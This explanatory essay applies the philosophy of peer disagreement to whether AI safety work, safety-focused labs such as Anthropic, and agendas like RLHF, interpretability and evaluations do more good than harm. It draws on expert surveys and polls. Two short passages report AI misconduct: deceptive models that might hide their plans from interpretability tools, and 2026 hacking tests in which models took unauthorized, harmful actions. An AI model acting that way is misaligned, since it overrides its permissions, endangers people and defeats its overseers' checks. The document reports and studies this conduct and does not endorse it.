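# Peer disagreement over whether AI safety efforts are net positive

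## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. People who know the field well disagree about whether it succeeds, and some think that some or all of it makes the world worse. In philosophy, a peer disagreement is a dispute between people who are about equally well placed to judge the matter. Philosophers have argued for some twenty years over what each side should believe on learning of the other's view.

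A researcher at an AI company tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The researcher puts the chance that this work does more good than harm at 0.75. A colleague who has read the same papers, seen the same internal results and thought about the matter for just as long puts it at 0.25. Neither has made an obvious mistake. What should the researcher believe after learning of the disagreement?

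The two numbers are credences, or degrees of belief in a claim, written on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A credence of 0.75 means odds of three to one in favor, and 0.25 means three to one against, so these two people are equally confident of opposite conclusions. Philosophers often count any difference in credence as a disagreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes as a slightly artificial but useful way to use the word. Someone at 0.9 and someone at 0.6 disagree in this sense, although both think the work probably helps.

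The peers disagree about whether AI safety work is net positive, meaning that, with all its effects counted, it makes the world better than it would have been without the work. This is a question about the work's sign, which is whether its total effect is good or bad, regardless of size. An effort that saves one life on balance has the same sign as one that saves a billion.

### Field, lab, agenda, job

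"The work" could mean the whole field of AI safety, the lab that employs the researcher, the line of research, or the researcher's own job.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes theoretical arguments about how advanced AI might go wrong, tests of what current models can do, attempts to read a model's internal computations, training methods that make models behave better, and proposals for regulation. Because the definition rests on aims, a project can belong to AI safety and still do harm, much as a drug trial belongs to medicine even if the drug kills patients. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that many people in the field use the name more narrowly, for work on catastrophes from future systems,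 and leave out bias, privacy and misinformation. People who argue about "the field" may therefore have different bodies of work in mind, but the disagreement over whether AI safety is net positive is mostly about the narrower one.

A safety-focused lab is a company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable of their day) and gives safety as a main reason for doing so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the usual example. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) assessed the company's effects as he left a grantmaking organization to work there. The harms he considered were its contributions to the race between AI companies, to the speed of progress and to the deployment of risky systems. The benefits were things a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as safety research on the most advanced models, credible public evidence of danger,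 and support for sensible regulation. He judged Anthropic net positive in expectation, with less confidence than he would have liked.

A research agenda is a line of work that many people pursue in many places, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists what such tests should look for, including knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, skill at psychological manipulation, and the kind of autonomy that makes loss of control more likely. It also acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A critic could therefore object that a company might treat a good result as proof of safety.

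An older dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward the kinds of answers people rate highly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers nonprofit, RLHF has helped developers control their models but has arguably sped up AI as a whole, because systems that do what people want are more useful. The guide's guess is that much research of this kind still reduces risk on balance, though it notes that people disagree sharply about which research does.

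The question can also be asked about one person's job. 80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs at frontier companies mainly speed up development. But some jobs target a specific danger, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person in such a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic, arguing that one more researcher would not improve the odds by much and that a binding agreement might keep any important safety insight inside the company.

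The four judgments can differ without contradiction, because part of a field can do good even if the field as a whole does harm. Someone might think that the field has done harm because it helped bring the leading AI companies into existence. (Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, writes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.) The same person might think that one safety-focused lab does good, because its rivals already exist and would keep racing without it. They might also think that RLHF did harm by turning models into products, but that a job protecting the good lab's model weights does good.

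Whether an institution is net positive is still some evidence about whether working there is. Carlsmith grants that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one is probably harmful. But the specific work a person does there can outweigh this. Carlsmith says he knows several safety-minded people at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he thinks it is good in expectation that they work there. So whether Anthropic is net positive did not settle whether he should take the job.

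### Three ambiguities in "net positive"

Two people who agree on what they are judging can still mean different things by "net positive" without realizing it.

People who ask whether AI safety work is net positive may mean its actual effect, which is how things turn out, or its expected effect, which is an average over the ways things might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the work has probability *p* of doing an amount of good *G*, and otherwise does an amount of harm *H*. Its expected effect is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is above zero only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *H*/*G*. Someone who puts *p* at 0.75 should therefore think the work a good bet as long as the possible harm is less than three times the possible good. If the harm would be ten times the good, then counting the good as 1, the expected effect is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75. Two people who accept all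 these figures could still give different answers, one saying "it probably helps" and the other "it does harm in expectation", because they are answering different questions. Someone who puts *p* at only 0.25 should still think the work a good bet if the possible good is more than three times the possible harm.

Real statements about AI safety mix claims about its actual effect with claims about its expected effect. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, says in remarks that Schmied quotes that the odds of having done good in the end are probably worse than 51 to 49, but he also calls AI safety high-impact work. The two claims are consistent if the stakes are large, since even a small edge can then have a large expected value. Schmied's own "maybe 60%" is a credence that the field has in fact been net positive so far, whereas Carlsmith's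 verdict on Anthropic is about expected effect, so the two can't be compared directly. The 0.75 and 0.25 in the opening case are credences about the actual effect.

The total effect of safety work can also differ from its marginal effect, which is the effect of adding a little more. A lab's first ten safety researchers might catch most of the dangerous flaws in its models. The eleventh might catch almost none and still help the company look responsible. Someone who praises safety research at that lab and someone who advises a friend against joining it could both be right. Carlsmith takes seriously a version of this worry, that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the field's talent, some of which would do more good elsewhere. The marginal effect can also be better than the total. If the field did its worst damage early, by drawing attention and money to AI, there may be little of that damage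 left to do, and the next researcher might only help.

The hardest ambiguity in calling something net positive is which world without it to compare with the actual one. For a job, the obvious choice is a world in which the company hires the next person on its list. Some people argue that, on this comparison, taking a mildly harmful job changes almost nothing. 80,000 Hours finds the argument weak because the company's offer is some evidence that its first choice would do the work better than the runner-up, and because an extra candidate means that more work gets done when talent is scarce.

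The possible comparison worlds differ more for a lab. Carlsmith feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but warns that this exercise can mislead because one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also believes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with present knowledge. So a critic and a defender of Anthropic may agree on all the facts if the critic calls it harmful compared with a world where everyone holds back, and the defender calls it helpful compared with the present race without Anthropic.

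Some disputes about the other world are factual, though, and agreeing on terms won't settle them. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky predicts what would happen if everyone who thinks AI very dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow a little, because plenty of others want to win and would take up the investment and much of the talent, and he thinks the result would be worse on the whole. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders, and the interview discusses whether this biases him. Someone who expects a mass departure to slow progress a great deal disagrees with him about how companies and investors behave.

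### Peers and their evidence

Suppose the researcher and the colleague have cleared all this up. They agree that they are discussing the actual effect of the researcher's job over the next few years, compared with a world in which the runner-up took the post. Their probabilities are still 0.75 and 0.25.

How the researcher should respond to that depends on how well placed the colleague is to judge the question. Croce, in the encyclopedia entry *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, notes wide agreement among philosophers that the researcher should move toward the view of a colleague who is clearly better placed, and need not move if the colleague is clearly worse placed. The difficulty starts when the two are epistemic peers, which in the loose sense means that each is about as likely as the other to judge the question correctly. Stricter definitions exist, and fewer people meet them. The researcher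 may know the tests better and the colleague may better understand how executives use the results, but they are still peers in the loose sense if these advantages roughly cancel out.

First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim. Here it would include whether a test result ever delayed a release, or whether rival companies copied a lab's safety policy. The colleague's opinion is higher-order evidence, which concerns how well someone, oneself included, has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the difference with a pilot who works out from the gauges and maps that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The pilot then notices that the plane is high enough for hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude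 get them right only half the time. The altitude bears on whether to trust the calculation, not on how much fuel is in the tank, and philosophers disagree about whether the pilot should therefore become less sure of reaching Hawaii.

Many philosophers treat disagreement as the same kind of warning. According to *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, the label "higher-order evidence" entered the debate about peer disagreement with papers that Thomas Kelly published in 2005 and 2010. If the colleague gives only the figure 0.25, the researcher learns nothing new about AI models or companies, but has reason to suspect that one of them has misread what they both know. The researcher's salary is a warning of the same sort, since people find it hard to judge clearly whether their own job does harm. If the colleague then mentions a test result the researcher had never seen, that result is ordinary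 first-order evidence, and the researcher should weigh it like any other fact.

A person can respond well to such news and still end up with a bad belief. If the researcher arrived at 0.75 by wishful thinking, even a faultless adjustment for the colleague's view may produce a credence that the evidence does not support. How to respond to a disagreement is therefore a separate question from what credence to hold afterwards. Whether to keep doing the job is a third question, because a person can suspend judgment about the work but must either do it or not.

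Philosophers mostly take one of two views on the question of belief, though there are several positions in between. Defenders of the conciliatory view think that someone who learns that a peer disagrees must move their credence toward the peer's. Defenders of the steadfast view think it can be rational to leave one's credence unchanged.

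## How informed people divide over AI safety work

The researcher at 0.75 and the colleague at 0.25 are fictional, but real people who know the field disagree just as sharply. One of the better records of this is 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* (Hilton, 2023). 80,000 Hours picked the 22 people it thought best informed, knowing that they held a range of views, and asked them whether someone who wants to reduce the danger from AI should take a job that involves capabilities work, which makes AI systems more capable. Eleven replied, and Hilton compiled their answers without names and almost unedited. The collection was out by mid-May 2023, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so it records opinion early in the present boom.

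### The 2023 answers on capabilities jobs

Three of the eleven experts were almost totally opposed. Expert 5 wrote that nobody had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) from destroying the world, so it was unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, release models openly or make AI companies look like good investments. Expert 3 thought the main effect of capabilities work was to "hasten the destruction of everything", and that this far outweighed side benefits such as influence over one's colleagues. Expert 9 called it extremely irresponsible to speed up progress so that a friendlier company reaches AGI first.

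Even these three allowed exceptions. Expert 5 would accept a job at a company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research closed. Expert 3 would accept advances that come from work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), if the team keeps them private. Expert 9 advised considering the team as well as the company, because some much-criticized companies have teams whose work probably helps.

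Experts 8, 10 and 11 gave qualified support. Expert 8 thought the line between capabilities and safety was too blurry to guide most career choices, and expected important safety ideas to come from areas that people now call capabilities. Expert 10 agreed that speeding up AI is bad, other things equal, but thought that one engineer usually speeds it up only a little, and that helping an organization do better safety research can easily outweigh that harm.

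Expert 11 thought the risk depended mostly on whether the first few companies to build transformative AI could deal with each other in good faith. The expert suggested that a capabilities job is worth taking if the person can, without deception, lower by 1 percent one major lab's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. A reduction a tenth that size might be too little. The expert also thought that an employee who has an idea that would bring AGI six months closer should probably not tell the employer.

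The other five fell in between. Expert 4 listed six considerations, some good, some bad and one that could be either. Expert 4 judged them similar in size and concluded that nobody should be confident of any answer. Expert 6 thought that you can tell little about whether a project does good or harm from the label "capabilities". Expert 6 worried most about published research that removes obstacles to AGI, such as work on cheaper ways to train large models that understand the world, and considered it probably harmful on balance, "but not obviously so".

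These answers show that well-informed people held such views, but not how common each view was. 80,000 Hours chose people partly for their variety, and half of them didn't reply, although it thought the eleven replies probably reflected the range fairly. The question was about capabilities jobs, so opposing those jobs doesn't mean opposing safety work. Expert 9 thought a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities does twice the good, because the choice slows capabilities and speeds up safety.

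In May 2024, 80,000 Hours revised its guide to jobs at frontier AI companies because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned. But it kept its overall verdict ("it's complicated") and still thought some people should take these jobs.

### Anthropic

The dispute is sharpest over Anthropic, because many people who work there joined out of concern about AI risk. Carlsmith hesitantly judged the company net positive in expectation, but he described himself as substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee or leader. He also thought it plausible that he would have pushed harder for regulation.

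One objection Carlsmith considered is that the field should concentrate on restraining AI development, perhaps to the point of a worldwide halt, and that this is best done from outside the companies because they have strong reasons to resist. He agreed that restraint is extremely important, but argued that most versions of it aim to buy time for learning how to make advanced systems safe, so people must also do that learning. He added that a frontier company can itself promote restraint. The strength of this last point depends on how often Anthropic does so.

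The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade of nine companies, but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks. The institute also listed Anthropic among the leading companies that were "retreating from prior commitments". Defenders can cite the ranking and critics the grade, but neither shows whether Anthropic does more good than harm. Anthropic could be the best company in a harmful industry and still do harm, or it could improve an industry that would exist without it, even with a D+.

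The usual argument against Anthropic's capabilities work is that another strong competitor makes every company move faster, so powerful AI arrives sooner and with less safety work done, despite Anthropic's good intentions. Some people who make this argument object only to the staff who make Anthropic's models more capable, not to its alignment researchers.

A common reply is to compare proportional increases in spending. Suppose the world spends $200 billion a year on capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety. A company that adds $10 billion to capabilities and $0.9 billion to safety raises capabilities spending by 5 percent and multiplies safety spending by ten. People who hold this view would be surprised if such a company made things worse, especially if investors would otherwise have given the $10 billion to a rival that cares less about safety.

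Critics answer that the same money doesn't produce the same amount of progress in alignment as in capabilities. If alignment needs a long chain of insights, each depending on the last, ten times the budget may shorten the work only a little. Some critics place most of their hope in stopping AI development, and for them extra alignment research doesn't make up for even a 5 percent speedup. The arithmetic also leaves out imitation. If a strong new model from one company leads three others to spend more, the company's own budget understates its effect.

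People inside the companies are divided too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

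Two months before, employees who had not resigned signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported more than 1,100 signers across the top AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Their signatures don't show what they think of their own employers, since someone can believe, as Carlsmith does, that the whole industry is moving too fast and still favor the company they work for.

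### Safety research inside the companies

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) argues, for four reasons, that technical safety researchers do harm in expectation by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Other critics of Anthropic often make an exception for its safety researchers.

Remmelt argues first that safety researchers can't catch up, because they look for general ways to contain AI models while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Remmelt also thinks that safety work advances capabilities, because methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and research on a dangerous ability can inspire colleagues to build it. The third concern is competitive pressure. Managers can move safety staff to other work, and long hours among people on the same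 payroll are bad for anyone's judgment. Finally, looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers, which Remmelt calls safety-washing.

Derek Shiller, replying under the post, asked whether it would really be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt would welcome employees who narrowed the systems' intended uses, as engineers in other industries do before certifying a machine. But if a safety job is close to ceremonial, Remmelt would rather the companies left it unfilled and were open about their recklessness. Shiller doubted that the research is ceremonial and thought even a ceremonial job has uses. Capabilities researchers may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone worried about it, and an insider can keep a record of ignored warnings or become a whistleblower.

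Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux. If employees exposed bad engineering practices, there would be some hope that having safety researchers at the companies was net good, but in early 2024 Remmelt saw no sign of employees doing this. Coxon's resignation is some evidence for Shiller's side, since it shows that an employee of a leading company will go public at some personal cost. But the posts Fortune quoted are warnings about where the industry is heading, while Remmelt had asked for evidence of particular abuses, such as copying private data.

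Hilton also replied, for 80,000 Hours, that a job at one of these companies can be the best next step for some people even if it has nothing to do with safety. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field argues, made the replacement argument under *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. The commenter argued that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the safety-washing will go on almost as well.

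Remmelt answered that this treats the choice as one person's. If 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. So the two sides are partly judging different actions. The commenter had in mind one person staying away, while Remmelt had in mind a boycott, which might achieve a good deal even if a single refusal would achieve nothing.

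### Three disputed agendas

Some of the same arguments apply to particular lines of research wherever people do them, such as RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings. Expert 6 in the 2023 collection defended aligning language models in general, arguing that it makes them more useful without noticeably deepening the underlying model's understanding of the world. Many researchers regard that understanding as a key driver of the danger from misalignment. On this view, alignment work should reduce risk because people can use the better-behaved models for further safety research and for defense against misaligned ones.

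Critics argue that customers buy a better-behaved model, and that the revenue and excitement help fund the next, more powerful one. Expert 8, who broadly favors such work, added that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous, because it may hide signs of a problem that will matter later or encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have considered too risky. 80,000 Hours argued in its career guide that aligning existing models probably makes them more useful without increasing the danger, and in February 2024 Remmelt asked what that claim was based on. Expert 6 could be right about how the training affects one model while the critics are right about how it affects investment. Working out whether the net effect is positive would require knowing how much of the spending on AI since 2022 happened because models had become pleasant to use, and neither side offered an estimate.

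Interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations, could reveal that a model has a hidden goal even though its behavior looks fine. In 2023, Expert 8 told 80,000 Hours that interpretability is among the fields that plausibly advance both safety and capabilities, since engineers who understand a model can also improve it. Expert 6, also responding to 80,000 Hours, pointed out that interpretability doesn't especially need more capable models, so it gives companies little excuse for building them.

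The charge of false comfort is more serious here. Remmelt complained of "pretty visualisations" that make a company seem to understand its models. A company could also be honestly mistaken, if a deceptive model had learned to keep its plans where researchers don't look. In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh put questions of this kind to both a panel of alignment researchers and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, 2026). Most of the readers expected deceptive AIs to be able to hide from interpretability tools, while the panel was close to evenly split. If the readers are right, a clean result would be weak evidence of safety in the models that most need checking.

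Evaluations, or tests for dangerous capabilities, have had the broadest support. In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *New Survey* and found overwhelming agreement that companies should run these tests. The tests are meant to find dangers before the public is exposed to them and to give the company or a regulator a reason to stop. Critics object that published results can show others which dangerous abilities are within reach, and that a company may present a pass as proof of safety.

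In 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions that caused real-world harm or could have done so. According to a second report from Fortune (2026), both companies then took steps to pause training while they investigated. A supporter of safety work can say that testing worked as intended, because it exposed a danger and led the companies to pause. A critic can say that the harm arose from the tests themselves, and that both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. Whether the tests reduced risk depends on what the companies would have done without them, which the pauses alone don't show.

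### What surveys have asked

No systematic survey of AI safety researchers has asked whether the field, a particular company or a particular agenda is net positive, though several have asked related questions.

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom they recruited through a post on LessWrong. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Most disagreed that people should not do alignment research that has some chance of also advancing capabilities, and most disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. They were keenest on evaluations and interpretability, but generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve alignment.

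Berg and colleagues suspect that the respondents see capabilities research as moving so fast that alignment work can add little to its speed. This would fit with the support of roughly two-thirds of them for pausing or slowing AI development. But the survey can't show how many people think the field does harm. A person may think a line of research should continue while doubting that it has helped so far, and those who conclude that alignment research is harmful are likely to leave the field and so be missing from the sample.

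Survey respondents also predicted their colleagues' answers, and they wrongly expected the community to see capabilities and safety work as incompatible. So a researcher who has the impression that most people in the field disagree with them may be wrong.

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked more directly about harm. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 experts about which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most, whether it could backfire, and what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. They reached no consensus about the mistakes. Common answers included that the community had supported the leading AGI companies, which led to racing, and that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. These complaints are nearly opposite, and each concerns something that others in the field consider an achievement. McLean warned against treating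 the interviews as a representative sample. Nobody took part from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organization whose leaders are among the most pessimistic about alignment.

A survey of attendees at a February 2026 summit for leaders in the field covered the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the likely date of AGI, and where the community should direct more or less effort. Like the others, the last question doesn't show whether respondents think safety work is net positive. It concerns marginal effects, and someone who wants less effort on one problem may only think another is more neglected.

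A few informal polls do ask whether safety efforts are net positive. *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, a LessWrong thread, let readers agree or disagree with the statement that Anthropic's "counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation", which is almost exactly the question Carlsmith answered. But the thread was meant to find good topics for debate, and the voters were whoever happened to visit, so it can't measure opinion among people who know the field well.

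### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is over a few questions of fact, including whether a safety-focused company makes the others race harder. Critics expect each strong model it releases to spur its rivals on. Expert 11 hoped that well-disposed people inside the big companies could build enough trust for the companies to agree on limits and enforce them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, said in September 2026 that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If they do, partly because of safety-minded staff, the critics' case will look weaker. A slowdown that ends as soon as one company fears falling behind would support the critics.

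People also disagree about how much extra time is worth. Expert 3 imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that survives for only 5 years after AGI arrives. If progress is steady, half of the problem can be solved in those 5 years. The other half takes 10 years of work beforehand, so anything that brings AGI closer than 10 years away is fatal. Others see advantages in an earlier arrival. Expert 4 noted that fewer groups might then be building AGI at the critical moment. Expert 6 thought that spending more on large models now could slow growth around the time of AGI, because less unused money would be left to pour in. Institutions would then have longer to adapt to nearly human-level systems.

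What would happen without a given lab or employee is a separate question. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both doubt that the industry would be better without its safety-minded members. Expert 8 estimated that one more researcher adds about one part in 6,000, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Expert 9 thought that talent is so concentrated that top researchers and engineers individually account for large amounts of progress. Both could be right about different people, in which case an average would be a poor guide for an exceptional researcher, who is also the hardest for a company to replace.

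Finally, people disagree about how hard alignment is. Some regard it as mainly an engineering problem, which researchers can solve by experimenting on increasingly advanced models. They have reason to value a safety-minded company at the frontier, where the best experiments will be possible. People who think alignment needs decades of theory, or that nobody will solve it in time, see the same company as using up time the world needs. This disagreement also affects the one about time, because a month of delay is worth far more if work on the problem has barely started than if the problem is nearly solved.

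## Whether the people who disagree count as peers

The researcher at 0.75 needs to know whether the colleague at 0.25 is a peer, which can mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls people who are about equally likely to be right "likelihood peers", a loose sense of the term. It uses two cases to show that being likelihood peers may not be enough to make a disagreement worrying.

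In the first case, someone who firmly believes that global warming is happening hasn't yet heard what Taylor thinks. Taylor knows and respects the scientific consensus, so the believer expects both of them to get the question right. But if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, the believer would be 95 percent confident that Taylor was wrong. In the second case, Danny and Janice have compared mathematics homework for years. When their answers differed, each was right 40 percent of the time, and both were wrong the other 20 percent. Danny now finds that Janice has a different answer to a new problem, and he knows of no advantage that either of them had. He should think her answer as likely to be right as his own.

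Janice is Danny's conditional peer because, before hearing her answer, he thought they would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed. Taylor is a likelihood peer but not a conditional one. The conciliatory argument needs conditional peers, since it assumes that once two people have disagreed, neither is more likely to have made the mistake. Vavova (2014), who defends the conciliatory view in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, defines a peer in this way. *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012) describes conciliation as moving toward the other person in proportion to how much one already trusted them, so the believer would move only a little toward Taylor.

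Two people can be about equally likely to be right overall without being about equally likely to be right when they disagree, because "about equally likely" allows a small difference. For a yes-or-no question, let *d* be the chance that they disagree and *r* the first person's lead in overall reliability. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the first person's chance of being right in that case is 1/2 + *r*/(2*d*). Suppose the believer has a 99 percent chance of being right about global warming, Taylor has a 97.2 percent chance, and they would disagree only 2 percent of the time. If they do disagree, the believer's chance of being right is 0.5 + 0.018/0.04 = 0.95. The believer's overall lead is less than two percentage points, but the odds in a disagreement are 19 to 1 because disagreement is so rare.

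Disagreement about AI safety work is common. If the researcher expected to disagree with the colleague 40 percent of the time, the same small lead would give the researcher only a 52 percent chance of being right when they disagree. A 75 percent chance would require a lead of 20 points, such as 80 percent reliability against the colleague's 60. When disagreement is this common, people who are roughly likelihood peers are also roughly conditional peers.

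The researcher should therefore ask, "Before I heard the figure 0.25, whom would I have expected to be right if we disagreed?" Conciliationists add that the answer must not rest on the disputed reasoning, a principle called Independence. Sherman points out in *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist* that there may be no honest way to recover the answer. Someone who learns that a level-headed acquaintance thinks climate change is a myth may be too shocked to work out how much they trusted that person a minute earlier.

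### Signs of expertise

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person's reliability on a question depends on their ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. A lab employee will usually have more evidence about the lab, having seen unreleased models and heard the arguments over whether to release them. An outside critic may know more about regulators or rival companies, and may have spent months considering whether the lab should exist while the employee was running tests. These differences might cancel out, but nobody knows how to weigh months of reflection against access to internal results.

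Some philosophers define peers more strictly, as people with the same evidence and equal intellectual virtues. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* rejects this definition with an example. A professional mathematician is better at math than most people, but isn't noticeably more likely to get 4 × 12 right, and so is not their superior on that question. Similarly, an employee's skill with neural networks makes them a better judge of the lab's total effect only if it helps them see things that effect depends on.

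In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Although the researcher and the colleague are not novices about AI, setting aside their own reasoning on a question, as Independence requires, puts them in much the same position. Goldman names five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

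A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert has a rebuttal for every point while the other has none. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence because they can come from practice at debating. The test is hard to apply to a lab employee, who may know of an unpublished result that answers the critic but not be free to mention it. The critic can usually publish a full case, so a reader who judges by the public exchange may underrate the employee.

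The number of experts on each side matters only if they judged at least partly for themselves. In Goldman's analysis, a second person's agreement adds support for a claim only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a critic is twice as likely to call a lab harmful when it is harmful as when it isn't, that verdict doubles the odds that the lab is harmful. A second critic who judges separately and equally well, and reaches the same verdict, doubles the odds again. A follower who would have repeated the first verdict whether or not it was true adds nothing. A thousand employees who joined because they already thought the lab did good therefore provide fewer than a thousand independent judgments, as do a thousand critics who all read the same few essays.

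Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement too, because certifiers pass people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts the certifiers consider fundamental. A job at a frontier lab is good evidence that someone can build or test models. A critic might have a doctorate in economics or a career in arms control. But no institution certifies people in estimating the total effect of AI safety work.

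On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the work sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of the work sponsored by drug companies. An employee has a salary and perhaps shares, while a critic may have a reputation that depends on staying critical. The employee's interest is usually larger and easier to see, so this sign favors the critic. But it is only one of the five, and it doesn't show how far off the employee's judgment is.

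### The missing track record

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can have about whether to trust an expert. His example is an eclipse predicted for April 22, 2130, in Santa Fe. Today only an astronomer can say whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there can see whether it does. A novice who has watched many such predictions come true can reasonably trust the astronomer's next one without knowing how it was made. This works because novices can check the predictions even though they couldn't have made them.

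Nobody has yet observed whether any AI safety effort does more good than harm in the long run. If a lab's largest effect is on whether humanity survives advanced AI, that effect is still in the future. Even later, nobody will be able to observe the net effect directly, because it is a comparison with a world that nobody will ever see. People may one day know that advanced AI arrived without catastrophe and still argue over whether Anthropic made that outcome more or less likely. They could also disagree about values, since whether a safer but poorer world is better is partly a moral question. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* contrasts weather forecasters, whom anyone can check against the weather, with supposed moral experts, for whom there seems to be no independent check.

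Forecasts from the past few years provide a partial track record. People predicted whether companies would keep their safety commitments, whether rivals would match a strong new model, and whether a dangerous test result would lead anyone to pause, and by 2026 some of these questions had been resolved. A critic who said in 2023 that leading companies would retreat from their commitments deserves some credit, as does an employee who said that rivals would soon match GPT-4. But each forecast covers only part of what determines whether safety efforts are net positive. Someone could predict company behavior very well and still misjudge the value of a month's delay.

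Whether the colleague counts as a peer affects how much the researcher should change their view. Vavova argues that the response to a disagreement should depend both on how close to a peer the other person seems and on how good one's reasons are for thinking them a peer. In one of her cases, two traffic officers with equally good records of spotting offenders disagree about whether a truck ran a red light, and each should clearly become less confident. Danny has years of marked homework to go on, but the researcher and the colleague have never had an answer checked on the question that divides them.

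### Elga's argument from allied disputes

When people have no track records to compare, they often judge one another by their opinions on related questions. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that this is legitimate and often gives people good reason not to count their opponents as peers.

His example is a pair of friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. To decide how likely Beth is to be right about abortion, Ann must set aside her own reasoning about it. But they also disagree about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and how central rights are to ethics, and Ann may keep her views on those. She thinks Beth is wrong about most of them, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth can reason the same way about Ann. Since neither considers the other a peer, the conciliatory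 view doesn't require either to give the other's opinion equal weight.

According to Sherman, Elga argues that if Ann sets aside the whole cluster of questions because Beth disputes all of it, she sets aside so much of her outlook that there is no longer any fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be.

Disputes over AI safety can have the same structure. Suppose an employee of an AI lab thinks that rival companies would race just as hard without the lab, that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years whatever the lab does, and that experiments on frontier models can solve alignment in time. A critic rejects all three claims. Even apart from their disagreement over whether the lab does good, each has three reasons to expect the other to answer that question wrongly.

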